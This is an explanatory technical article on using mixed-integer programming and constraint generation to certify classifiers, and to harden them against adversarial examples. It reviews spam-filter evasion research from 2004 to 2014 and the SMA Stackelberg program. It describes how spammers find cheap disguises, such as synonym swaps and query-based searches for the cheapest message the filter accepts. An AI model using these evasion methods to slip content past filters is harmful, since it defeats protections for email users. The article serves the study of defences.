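# Mixed-integer programming with constraint generation for certifying and hardening neural networks against adversarial examples

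## Adversarial examples, mixed-integer programs and constraint generation

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned image. An attacker can often get the wrong label by changing the input, usually only slightly, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have applied mixed-integer programming with constraint generation, a method from operations research, to this problem in two ways, hardening and certification. Hardening means choosing a classifier's parameters so that it still works after attackers have responded to it. Certification means proving that no adversarial example exists near a given input. The hardening work began in 2014 with a program that trains linear classifiers, not neural networks, to filter spam. Certification of neural networks followed a few years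 later.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

The simplest classifier here is a linear email filter. It represents an email as a list of zeros and ones, one entry for each word in a vocabulary, and assigns each word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words present to get a score, and blocks the email if the score exceeds a threshold.

A neural network stacks many such sums. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result u through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max{0, u}. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Without the nonlinearity, the whole network would be one linear function. A ReLU network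 is instead made up of linear pieces, and its formula can change only when the pattern of active units changes. Huchette and colleagues build a network with four ReLUs per layer whose number of linear pieces is 4 to the power of its depth, so ten layers give more than a million. Checking the pieces one at a time is impractical for a large network, but a yes-or-no variable for each unit describes all of them at once.

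NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples to 2004 work on linear spam filters and dates those for image-classifying networks to about a decade later. *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques* (Kronqvist, 2024) shows a handwritten 9 that a network classifies as a 4 after each pixel changes by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Any claim of robustness has to specify which changes to an input it covers. The perturbation set contains every version of the input that those changes can produce, and a classifier is robust at that input if it labels every member of the set correctly. For images, the set is usually a ball, meaning all images within some radius ε of the original. Distance can mean the largest change to any single pixel, as in the 0.05 above, or the total change over all pixels, and the two give quite different sets. A ball is a poor fit for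 email because spammers delete words or swap in synonyms, so the set has to contain the versions those edits produce.

Testing a classifier against known attacks can reveal failures, but finding none is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust. According to NIST, one research team circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. NIST names three kinds of defence that have held up better: training on adversarial examples, averaging predictions over random noise, and formal verification. Training on adversarial examples usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and formal verification is difficult to apply to large networks. Hardening by constraint generation is related to training on adversarial examples, and certification by mixed-integer programming is a form of formal verification.

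### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program is the problem of finding values for variables that maximise or minimise a linear function while satisfying linear constraints. Suppose a buyer has 3 units of money, and two items cost 2 units each and are worth 5 and 1. Let x1 and x2 be the fractions of the first and second items that the buyer takes. Maximising 5x1 + x2 subject to 2x1 + 2x2 ≤ 3, with both variables between 0 and 1, is a linear program. In the optimal solution, the buyer takes all of the first item and half of the second, for a value of 5.5.

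If the shop doesn't sell halves, x1 and x2 must each be 0 or 1, and the best value drops to 5. This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. The version that allows fractions is called its LP relaxation. Allowing fractions can only add options, so 5.5 is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the MILP's best value. The bound is quick to compute, while solving a MILP can take exponentially longer.

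Branch and bound gets from the upper bound to the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Here x2 came out fractional, so the solver tries both permitted values. With x2 = 0, the relaxation gives a whole-number solution worth 5. With x2 = 1, the relaxation reaches only 3.5, which is worse than the 5 already found, so the solver drops that case without splitting it further. Solvers also use cuts, which are added linear constraints that remove fractional solutions but no valid whole-number solution. In the example, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 is a cut because the two items together need more than the 3 units available. The fractional solution violates this constraint, and adding it makes the relaxation give 5 immediately.

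Whole-number variables also let a linear program express if-then conditions. Suppose a nonnegative quantity y must be 0 when a binary variable z is 0, and can be anything up to 73 when z is 1. The inequality y ≤ 73z enforces this. It is called a big-M constraint, where M is the constant (here 73). M must be at least as large as any value y can legitimately take. Kronqvist derives the 73 from a unit that computes 5a − 4b + 3, where a lies between −10 and 10 and b between −5 and 5. Its maximum, at a = 10 and b = −5, is 50 + 20 + 3 = 73. A few inequalities of this sort and one binary variable reproduce a ReLU exactly, which is how a trained network is encoded in a MILP.

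The drawback appears in the relaxation, where the constraint at z = 1/2 allows y up to 36.5, and a carelessly chosen M of 1,000 would allow 500. A loose M never makes the exact answer wrong, but it weakens the upper bounds that branch and bound uses to discard cases, so the search has to examine more of them.

### Attackers who move second

An attacker can usually examine or probe a classifier before choosing an input. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice first, anticipating how one or more followers will respond. The corresponding optimisation problem is a bilevel program, which has a second optimisation problem among its constraints. Labbé (2020), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimitization, Linear Bilevel Problems, and Maybe Beyond*, writes it as maximising f(x, y), where y must maximise the follower's objective g(x, y) given the leader's x.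 For a spam filter, x would be the filter's weights and y the attacker's edited message. *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2026) is a textbook on such problems.

If the game is zero-sum, the attacker's gain is exactly the learner's loss, so the learner needs to track only the worst attack. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models neural network training as such a game. The learner, as leader, picks the network's parameters from a bounded range, and the attacker, as follower, then picks a perturbation of size at most ε for every input. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists and that the leader's equilibrium strategy solves the usual adversarial training problem.

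A spammer wants a message to get past the filter with as much of its content intact as possible, and doesn't particularly care how confidently the filter errs. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) consider the zero-sum assumption overly conservative for this case, and model an attacker who weighs successful evasion against the cost of altering the message. They define a classifier's adversarial risk as its loss after such attackers have responded to it.

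### Constraint generation

In principle, a learner could write one constraint for every possible attack and solve the resulting program, but there are usually too many attacks. If a message contains 1,000 different words and the attacker may delete any five, there are more than eight trillion edited versions.

Constraint generation starts with a few constraints and adds others only when a solution violates them. The master problem is the program with the constraints collected so far. In each round, the algorithm solves the master problem and passes the solution to an oracle, which searches for the constraint that the solution violates most. When the constraints represent attacks, the oracle is called an attack oracle. It takes the current classifier and returns the attacker's best input, or an approximation to it. The algorithm adds the corresponding constraint to the master problem and repeats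 until the oracle finds no violation.

An example with two words shows the whole procedure. A filter gives the words nonnegative weights w1 and w2, whose sum is at most 1. (The example leaves out legitimate mail, so this limit stands in for the harm that heavy weights would do to it.) A malicious message contains both words, and the attacker may delete one. The learner maximises t, the lowest score the attacker can achieve. At the start, the master problem contains only the unedited message, so its one constraint on t is t ≤ w1 + w2.

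In round one, any weights that sum to 1 are optimal, and the solver happens to return w = (1, 0) with t = 1. The oracle deletes word 1, leaving a message that contains only word 2. This message has a score of 0, so the master problem gains the constraint t ≤ w2.

The solution in round two puts all the weight on word 2, with w = (0, 1) and again t = 1. The oracle then deletes word 2, so the score is again 0 and the new constraint is t ≤ w1.

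In round three, the constraints require t ≤ w1 and t ≤ w2. Adding them gives 2t ≤ w1 + w2 ≤ 1, so t is at most 1/2, and w = (1/2, 1/2) achieves it. Either deletion then leaves a score of 1/2, and no attack gives a lower score, so the loop stops.

The algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds on the best possible guarantee meet. Because the master problem omits some attacks, its t is an upper bound on what any filter could guarantee. The score after the oracle's attack is what the current weights guarantee, so it is a lower bound. In the three rounds, the upper bounds were 1, 1 and 1/2, and the lower bounds were 0, 0 and 1/2. Once the bounds meet, no further attack needs checking, even if the master problem still omits many. The eight-trillion case is no harder for the oracle, which only has to delete the five heaviest words.

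Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, prove in general that the loop ends. (They minimise where the example maximises, so their upper and lower bounds are swapped.) Suppose the loop continues as long as some constraint is violated by more than a tolerance V. Every later solution must satisfy the constraint that an earlier one broke by more than V. If no constraint function changes faster than a rate G as the variables move, those two solutions lie more than V/G apart. A ball of radius R can hold only a limited number of solutions that far apart, so the loop runs for at most (RG/V + 1)^n rounds with n variables.

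That limit is enormous for realistic n, but the method needs far fewer rounds in practice. Mutapcic and Boyd report that around ten rounds is typical, and that a 40-antenna design problem took 20 at a tight tolerance. Their proof does not require the constraints to be convex, but without convexity the master problem may be too hard to solve.

The proof requires an exact oracle. An approximate one underestimates the violation, so the loop can stop too early. If the oracle in round one had tested only the deletion of word 2, it would have found a score of 1 and no violation. The loop would then have stopped at w = (1, 0), a filter that deleting word 1 defeats completely.

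The upper bound also depends on the example being zero-sum. An attacker who minimises a different objective might respond to a new option by switching to an edit that hurts the learner less. A master problem with fewer attacks is then no longer guaranteed to be optimistic.

The same loop has several names. In robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under uncertain data, *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) calls it the "adversarial approach" or cutting planes. The paper compares it with the main alternative, which is to reformulate the worst case as ordinary constraints from the outset. For the two-word filter, that would mean writing t ≤ w1 and t ≤ w2 at the start. Reformulation is attractive when the attacker's problem has a simple analytical solution, and constraint generation is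 the fallback when it doesn't.

### The hardening program and the certification program

The two-word example is a hardening program whose variables are the classifier's weights, and each generated constraint represents an attack. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) used this arrangement for a linear filter facing many spammers, each trying to preserve their own message.

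The arrangement works well because the score is linear in the weights once the message is given. In a network, however, the second layer multiplies its weights by outputs that depend on the first layer's weights, so even a single attack produces a constraint with many products of unknowns. Kronqvist sets up such a program to fine-tune a network against a few adversarial examples. The larger cases have about 200,000 variables, so he sees no hope of finding or verifying a global optimum and settles for solutions that nearly satisfy the constraints.

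In certification, the weights are constants and the input is the variable. The program searches the perturbation set for the input that maximizes a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. Because the weights are constant, each unit's incoming sum is linear, and only the ReLUs need binary variables. If the maximum is negative for every wrong label, the result is a certificate, a proof that no input in the set changes the label. If it is positive for any wrong label, the solution is an adversarial example. The exact maximum is often unnecessary, because an upper bound below zero from a relaxation is enough for a certificate. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives such bounds as the reason to prefer mixed-integer programming to local search, which can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them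 out.

The constraints that a certification program generates are therefore cuts, which tighten the relaxation of the network. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that receives x1 + x2 − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the ReLU receives −0.5 and outputs 0, but the big-M relaxation permits an output of 0.25 by setting the binary variable to 1/2. The inequality y ≤ 0.5x2, where y is the output, holds for every input to the unit and lowers the maximum permitted output at that point to 0. Without cuts, errors of this kind add up over many units until the relaxation contains "adversarial examples" that the real network would classify correctly.

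An exact attack oracle also provides certification inside the hardening loop. If the two-word filter blocks every message that scores above 0.4, the last oracle call certifies the filter for that message, since neither deletion brings the score below 1/2. The call takes almost no computation for a linear filter and simple deletions. For a network, it requires solving a MILP, and each solution yields at most one adversarial example, so Kronqvist rules out collecting large numbers of them this way.

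## Models of classifier evasion, 2004 to 2014

An attack oracle requires a precise model of the attacker's goal. Research on spam filtering produced several such models over about a decade. In most, the attacker starts from the message they would ideally send and looks for an edit with a low penalty that gets it past the filter. The models differ in which edits they allow, how they penalize those edits, and whether the attacker's gain equals the learner's loss.

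### Evasion as an integer program

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied naive Bayes filters, which were then standard for spam. A naive Bayes filter is a linear filter in which each word's weight is the logarithm of how much likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Call the amount by which a blocked message's score exceeds the threshold the gap. A spammer has to lower the score by at least the gap, and wants the cheapest set of changes that does so. Dalvi and colleagues wrote this as an integer program with a binary variable δ for each possible change:

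minimise Σ cost × δ, subject to Σ (reduction in score) × δ ≥ gap,

with at most one change per feature. If even the cheapest solution costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original.

The program is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem as a special case, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, but it is easy in practice. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to a grid and used dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers for smaller gaps and fewer words. When spammers could only replace words with synonyms, the attack took under 5 milliseconds per email on average.

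The learner then responds to this attack with a new filter. For each incoming message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the attacker would have turned into it. The filter therefore treats a message full of innocent words as suspicious if it is the easiest disguise for a lot of likely spam.

The test data included Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When spammers substituted synonyms instead of adding words, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. These results overstate the new filter's performance, because the spammers were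 still attacking the old one.

If the game continued, it would move towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies (possibly randomised) in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues did not pursue this equilibrium because the best known algorithms for finding one take time exponential in the number of strategies, and n yes-or-no features already give 2^n possible messages and 2^(2^n) ways to label them. They also considered it highly unrealistic to assume, as an equilibrium requires, that the opponent plays optimally.

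In a repeated version of the game, the attacker kept treating the filter as naive Bayes. When spammers could add words, the filter's performance ended up alternating between two values. Spammers padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and after retraining those words no longer helped. Spammers then stopped using the words, so a round later the words looked legitimate again.

### Finding the cheapest accepted message by trial

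The spammer in that model knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and gave the attacker only a test account, to which they can send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker also starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. The goal is the cheapest accepted message, where the cost of turning the ideal message x into x′ is a weighted l1 distance:

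c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would hurt a spammer more than removing most other words.

If features can take any real value, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek show that a polynomial number of queries is enough to get as close to the minimum cost as desired.

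Yes-or-no features are harder, since even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. Suppose the other words have whole-number weights, the threshold is a whole number t, and the given word has weight 1/2. Adding the word changes the decision only if the weights of the other words present sum to exactly t, and deciding whether a subset of numbers has a given sum is a known NP-complete problem.

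Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without the attacker knowing that minimum. It starts from the accepted message, undoes any single unnecessary change, and tries replacing any two changes with one new change. It stops when neither step gives an accepted message. If another accepted message had fewer than half as many changes as the result, at least one of its changes would have to lower the score by more than the result's two weakest changes combined, and the algorithm would have made that swap before stopping.

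This proof assumes that every change has the same cost. Li and Vorobeychik later cite the factor of two for weighted costs, but the published algorithm doesn't guarantee it in that case. If deleting either of two words would get the message through, at costs of 100 and 1, the algorithm can stop at the deletion that costs 100 because it never makes one-for-one swaps.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with the attacker choosing from 23,000 English dictionary words. The median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter, another linear type. The number of changes was typically within 17% of the minimum and never more than 50% above it. The attack needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, but only 25,000 when the attacker was restricted to the 1,000 most common words. These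 figures exclude the runs in which the attack never found a word that changed the decision, 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy.

An approximate algorithm like this can end training too early if it is used as the attack oracle. Suppose a spammer will tolerate up to 5 changes and the best disguise takes 4. The factor-of-two guarantee still allows the algorithm to return a disguise with 8 changes, so training could stop even though an acceptable disguise exists.

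### Training against the worst edit

Some researchers made the learner's problem easier by assuming the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the attacker delete up to K features from each training example, including legitimate mail. They measured damage by the hinge loss, which is zero for an example classified correctly with a margin of at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1.

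For fixed weights, the worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Finding them is a small integer program whose linear-programming relaxation has the same optimum. Globerson and Roweis replaced the attacker's maximisation with the dual of this relaxation, a minimisation with the same optimal value, and merged it into the learner's own minimisation. This gives a single quadratic program, called FDROP, that needs no constraint generation.

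FDROP has roughly one variable for every feature of every training example, which limited it to about a thousand examples with a thousand features. As up to 150 of the 784 pixels were removed from images of handwritten digits, its error rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier trained without an attacker in mind. The pixels were chosen at random, however, so the test measured robustness to noise more than robustness to attacks.

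Globerson and Roweis then worked with Teo and colleagues on *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), which replaced the single large program with column generation. Each constraint in a program corresponds to a variable, or column, in its dual, so column generation on one program is constraint generation on its dual. For each training example, an oracle looks for the edit that causes the greatest loss. The method allows almost any set of edits, as long as the worst one can be found efficiently.

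This made it possible to solve much larger problems. The spam test used 4,000 training emails with 206,908 features, for which FDROP would have needed more than 800 million variables. Training against an attacker who could multiply the counts of up to ten words by anything from 0.5 to 8 raised accuracy from 74.75% to 83.71%. Training against deletions alone gave an accuracy of 81.73%.

The model is restricted to zero-sum games, in which the attacker chooses the edit that maximizes the learner's loss. For a linear classifier, the loss from each possible edit is a convex function of the weights. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so any local minimum of the learner's problem is a global minimum. This argument does not apply if the attacker chooses edits by some other criterion.

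### An attacker with a separate goal

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) dropped the zero-sum assumption. In its model, the learner commits to a filter, and a "data generator" then changes the messages to minimise its own loss plus a penalty on the squared distance each message moves.

Such a bilevel program is generally very hard to solve, but the squared distance makes this one manageable. The attacker's best response moves each message x to x + τw, where w is the filter's weight vector and τ is a single number for that message. One equation determines each τ, so these equations can replace the attacker's optimisation problem as ordinary constraints. The combined problem is still not convex, and standard solvers find only local optima.

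The derivation also requires real-valued features and a smooth, convex loss for the attacker. Applied to a bag of words, the formula changes the value of every word with nonzero weight, perhaps lowering "free" from 1 to 0.8, even though word counts must be whole numbers. The model also treats all senders, honest and dishonest, as one player.

Brückner and Scheffer trained on small samples of old email and tested on later messages from four collections. Their best version significantly beat an ordinary SVM in 69 comparisons and lost 6. Against an earlier model in which both players move at once, it won 16 and lost 14. The game models gained little on a collection that covered only a few months, presumably because the spam hadn't had time to change. Testing on later messages from real spammers is more realistic than simulating deletions, though the spammers weren't responding to these particular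 filters.

### Replacing a word with a synonym

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik returned to binary features and to Lowd and Meek's attacker. They treated each spam message in the training data as the ideal message of a separate attacker, who seeks the lowest-cost version that the filter accepts. Each attacker has a query limit and a cost limit, and sends the ideal message unchanged if the search finds no accepted version within the cost limit.

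They argue that the l1 distance overprices a common trick. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" has changed two features, so with unit weights the edit costs 2, although the sales pitch is the same. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution. They give each feature i a class Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes and define the cost as

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|,

where j ranges over the members of Fᵢ that the attacker changed. A feature whose class is unchanged adds nothing.

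In a vocabulary of just "money" and "cash", which can substitute for each other, an ideal message containing only "money" is x = (1, 0), and an edited one containing only "cash" is x′ = (0, 1). The term for "money" compares its ideal value of 1 with the new value of "cash", also 1, and the term for "cash" compares its ideal value of 0 with the new value of "money", also 0. Both terms are 0, so the swap has a cost of 0. Deleting "money" without a replacement still has a cost of 1, as does adding "cash" while keeping "money".

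Treating swaps as free is an idealisation, since a message full of misspellings presumably sells less. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked at what point substitutions would make spam ineffective. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the choice of classes and the cost limit should account for this, and that where to set the limit was an open question.

### Why a filter under attack should keep more features

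Designers of spam filters often discard all but the most informative words, because a filter with too many features can overfit its training data. Cross-substitution is a reason to keep more words. If a filter uses "money" but ignores "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and remove evidence of spam without adding any that the filter detects.

Li and Vorobeychik measured the effect on three data sets. They ranked features by how much each differed between the two classes, kept the top n, trained a classifier and then attacked it.

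| Data set | Training / test examples per split | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 / 2,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-Spam | 1,158 / 289 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 / 119 | 5 to 200 |

The classifiers were naive Bayes, SVMs with linear and radial basis function (RBF) kernels, and a neural network. The simulated attacker used Lowd and Meek's algorithm, extended to the new cost function, and could make unlimited queries. In the main experiments, a word's substitutes were words that differed from it by at most two letters. The algorithm's guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, so it may have missed lower-cost attacks on the RBF SVM and the network. If it did, their error under attack would be higher than measured.

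Without an attacker, error typically stopped falling once the classifier used a certain number of features. Under attack, the best number of features tended to be larger, with either cost function. Evasion could also account for most of the error when much of the traffic was malicious. Larger classes of substitutes made error rise more steeply.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the evidence that evasion raises error. The same NeurIPS reviewer saw no shift in most of the plots and questioned whether the trade-off existed. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the error curves often have a flat stretch, and that they had chosen the smallest number of features that reached the minimum. This choice matters because on a flat curve a designer could keep more features without raising error, even with no attacker. They did not claim that the shift was universal, and they named a case where it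 did not appear.

Li and Vorobeychik also tried merging each class of substitutes into one feature that records whether any member is present. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the filter's input unchanged, but the designer has to list the substitutes in advance. Their more general remedy, the SMA program, sets the weights of a linear classifier while accounting for the attackers' responses.

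## One learner against many evaders: the 2014 Stackelberg program

A spammer can adapt to a filter that learns only from past attacks. Li's *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments* illustrates this with a filter that blocks any message scoring above 1. "Cheap" has a weight of 1 and "mortgage" a weight of 1.5, so a message with both words scores 2.5. The spammer adds "Joy" and "Oregon", each with a weight of −1, and the score drops to 0.5. Retraining changes the four weights to 1.5, 2, −0.5 and −0.5, which raises the score back to 2.5. The spammer can then look for other words to add.

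Li and Vorobeychik wanted to choose the classifier's weights using a loss that accounts for how spammers would respond to those weights. They called their program the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model (SMA), because one learner commits to a classifier and many adversaries then respond. The classifier is linear, and neural networks appear in the experiments only as baselines.

### What the learner minimises

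Let w be the list of word weights and xᵢ the list of zeros and ones that represents message i, so the message's score is w·xᵢ. In this section, the filter blocks a message as malicious if its score is positive and lets it through otherwise.

The model assigns a separate adversary to each malicious training message, so an Enron training set with 1,586 spam messages gives the learner 1,586 opponents. Li and Vorobeychik justify this by revealed preference, arguing that the spam people send shows what they would like to send. This inference is weaker if the spammers had already disguised their messages to get past an earlier filter.

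Write x̃ᵢ for the message that adversary i sends after seeing w. The learner chooses w to minimise

α Σ max(0, 1 + w·xᵢ) + (1 − α) Σ max(0, 1 − w·x̃ᵢ) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where the first sum runs over legitimate messages, the second over malicious ones and the third over words. The first two sums are hinge losses. A legitimate message adds to the loss unless it scores −1 or less, and a malicious one adds to it unless its disguised version scores at least 1. The constant α sets how much blocking legitimate mail matters relative to missing spam. The last sum is an l1 penalty, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful words to exactly zero and so does the work of feature selection.

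The problem is hard because x̃ᵢ depends on w. If a small change in the weights raises the score of a spammer's preferred disguise from −0.01 to 0.01, the disguise stops working, the spammer switches to another message, and the loss can jump. Binary variables can represent these jumps exactly.

### Two models of the attacker

In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik worked out SMA for two kinds of attacker. The first, cost minimisation with budget constraint (CMBC), has the same goal and cost limit as the 2014 attacker, but knows the classifier and its scores instead of having a limited number of queries. Adversary i minimises c(x′, xᵢ) subject to w·x′ ≤ 0, and uses the ideal message instead if the cost exceeds a limit B.

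Without the cost limit, every spammer could evade the filter by deleting everything. The filter as written has no separate threshold term, so a message containing none of its words scores 0 and gets through.

The second attacker balances evasion cost and success (BECS), choosing x′ to minimise

min{0, w·x′} + c(x′, xᵢ).

A lower score helps this attacker only once it is below zero, because a blocked message gains the attacker nothing. The first term makes the problem non-convex, so Li and Vorobeychik replace it with w·x′. They add the rule that the attacker sends the ideal message if it already gets through, or if the best edited message is still blocked. When evasion is worthwhile, the replacement doesn't change the attacker's best message. The new objective is never lower than the old one and equals it for every message that gets through, so the best evading message minimises both.

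A small example shows how the two attackers differ. Suppose a spammer's ideal message scores 2, the cost limit is 2, and only three edited versions are available.

| Edited message | Cost | Score | Hinge loss to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The CMBC attacker sends B, the lowest-cost version that evades the classifier. The BECS attacker adds score and cost, which gives −1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C. It sends A, which has the lowest total.

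### Turning the responses into linear constraints

SMA represents the attackers' options as a fixed list, a matrix T with one column Tₐ for each possible edited message, or attack, a. Every column is a known list of zeros and ones, so the cost cₐᵢ of attack a to adversary i is a constant that can be computed in advance. The solver uses only these constants, so the method works equally well with a weighted distance, the cross-substitution cost or any other cost function.

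A second constant, Qₐᵢ, is 1 if attack a is within adversary i's cost limit and 0 otherwise. The program then needs two kinds of binary variable:

- zₐᵢ is 1 if adversary i chooses attack a. Each adversary chooses exactly one, so Σₐ zₐᵢ = 1.
- rₐ is 1 if attack a gets through the filter.

The score of the message that adversary i actually sends is

eᵢ = Σₐ zₐᵢ w·(Qₐᵢ Tₐ + (1 − Qₐᵢ) xᵢ).

If the chosen attack is within the limit, eᵢ is its score; otherwise, eᵢ is the score of the ideal message. The learner's loss from adversary i is max(0, 1 − eᵢ).

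The constraint (2rₐ − 1) w·Tₐ ≤ 0 links rₐ to the weights. If rₐ is 1, the attack's score must be zero or less, and if rₐ is 0, the score must be zero or more. An attack that scores exactly 0 satisfies the constraint with either value, so the solver can count it as blocked even though it gets through. An implementation needs a small margin around zero to prevent this.

Next comes the best-response constraint, which makes each adversary pursue their own interest. For every adversary i and every attack a′,

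Σₐ zₐᵢ cₐᵢ ≤ cₐ′ᵢ + M(1 − rₐ′).

The left side is the cost of the chosen attack. If a′ gets through, the last term is zero, and the chosen attack cannot cost more than a′. If the filter blocks a′, the large constant M makes the constraint irrelevant. In the example, A and B get through, so the chosen attack can cost at most 1, which rules out A.

Two of these expressions multiply a weight by a binary variable, and a linear program cannot contain products of variables. The remedy is a new variable p for each product z × wⱼ, with four inequalities known as McCormick inequalities:

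−Mz ≤ p ≤ Mz and wⱼ − M(1 − z) ≤ p ≤ wⱼ + M(1 − z).

The first pair forces p to be 0 when z is 0, and the second pair forces p to equal wⱼ when z is 1. The hinge losses and absolute values are easier to handle. A variable S with S ≥ 0 and S ≥ 1 − eᵢ equals the hinge loss at the optimum, because minimising pushes S down to the larger of the two bounds.

The McCormick inequalities are exact only when z is a whole number. With M = 10, wⱼ = 1 and z = 1/2, they allow p to be anything from −4 to 5, although the true product is 0 or 1 when z is 0 or 1. M must be at least as large as any weight in the optimal solution, and a safe value can be very large. Setting all weights to 0 gives every message a hinge loss of 1, so the penalty in an optimal solution cannot exceed the weighted total of those losses. With α = 1/2, λ = 1, 1,586 legitimate messages and 100 adversaries, this argument guarantees only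 that no weight exceeds 843. An M that large makes the LP relaxation loose, which slows branch and bound.

For BECS, the attacker's loss w·Tₐ + cₐᵢ replaces the cost in the best-response constraint, and the variables p already handle the extra products. This attacker does not have to get past the classifier, so Li and Vorobeychik drop the constraint that determines rₐ. Taken literally, that leaves rₐ free, and an implementer has to fix it at 1 because a solver could otherwise set it to 0 everywhere and switch off the best-response constraints.

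### Errors in the printed program

The programs printed in 2014 and 2018 need other corrections too. In the text of both papers, a positive score means malicious, as it does here. But the printed losses are max(0, 1 − w·xᵢ) for legitimate messages and max(0, 1 + eᵢ) for malicious ones, and rₐ = 1 requires a score of zero or more. These formulas are consistent with each other if a positive score means benign. Combining them with the text's convention would train a filter to block legitimate mail and deliver spam.

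The program displayed in 2014 also lacks the best-response constraint, although Li and Vorobeychik state it in the text. The version in Li's slides omits it too, but the 2018 program includes it. Without this constraint, the solver can assign each adversary whichever attack is best for the learner, as if the spammers were cooperating.

Even the 2018 program has no constraint that requires the chosen attack to get past the filter. In the example, C costs less than B, so choosing C satisfies the best-response constraint. A solver would choose C because the filter blocks it and the learner's loss is 0, but a real spammer would gain nothing from sending it. Adding zₐᵢ ≤ rₐ fixes this for CMBC. The program then has no solution when every attack in T fails, unless each adversary can always fall back on sending the ideal message at a nominal cost just above the limit.

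The NeurIPS reviewers had little chance to catch these errors because the submission lacked the final program and the algorithm. One reviewer asked for both, and Li and Vorobeychik promised to include the full algorithm in the published version.

### Solving the program in rounds

A complete T has a column for every possible message, or 2ⁿ columns for n words. Li and Vorobeychik told the reviewers that the program then has on the order of m × 2ⁿ constraints, where m is the number of malicious messages, which is about 1.7 trillion for 1,586 messages and 30 words. Solving time can also grow exponentially with the size of the program, so they considered the full version hopeless for all but toy problems.

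They made it smaller by clustering the adversaries and generating the attacks as needed. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the malicious messages into 100 clusters, and replace each cluster with a single adversary whose ideal message is the cluster's mean.
2. Fill T with a few random attacks and solve the MILP for the weights w.
3. For each of the 100 adversaries, run the attack oracle against w and add the resulting attack to T.
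4. Solve the MILP again with the larger T. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the oracle finds no attack that is not already in T.

All adversaries share T, so an attack that the oracle finds for one becomes an option for the other 99. Its cost to each adversary depends on that adversary's ideal message. The loop must end because there are only 2ⁿ possible attacks.

For CMBC, the oracle is the extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, starting from a randomly selected legitimate message. For BECS, Li and Vorobeychik use coordinate greedy, which repeatedly picks a random feature and changes it if that lowers the attacker's score plus cost. The search can stop at a message that no single change improves but that isn't the best attack, so they run it from several random starting points. In their tests, the probability of missing the best attack fell close to zero after relatively few restarts.

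The master problem grows quickly even with these measures. With 100 adversaries, one round can add 100 attacks. Each attack needs a choice variable for every adversary and one variable for whether it gets through, so the round adds 10,100 binary variables. With 30 words, it also adds about 300,000 variables for the products of choices and weights, each with its own McCormick inequalities.

### Whether the solution is exact

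In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik described the result of this loop as "locally optimal". In 2018, they called the approach exact and the first to compute an optimal solution for their two attacker models. The 2018 description fits a corrected program that lists every malicious message separately and includes every possible attack in T, but not the algorithm they ran.

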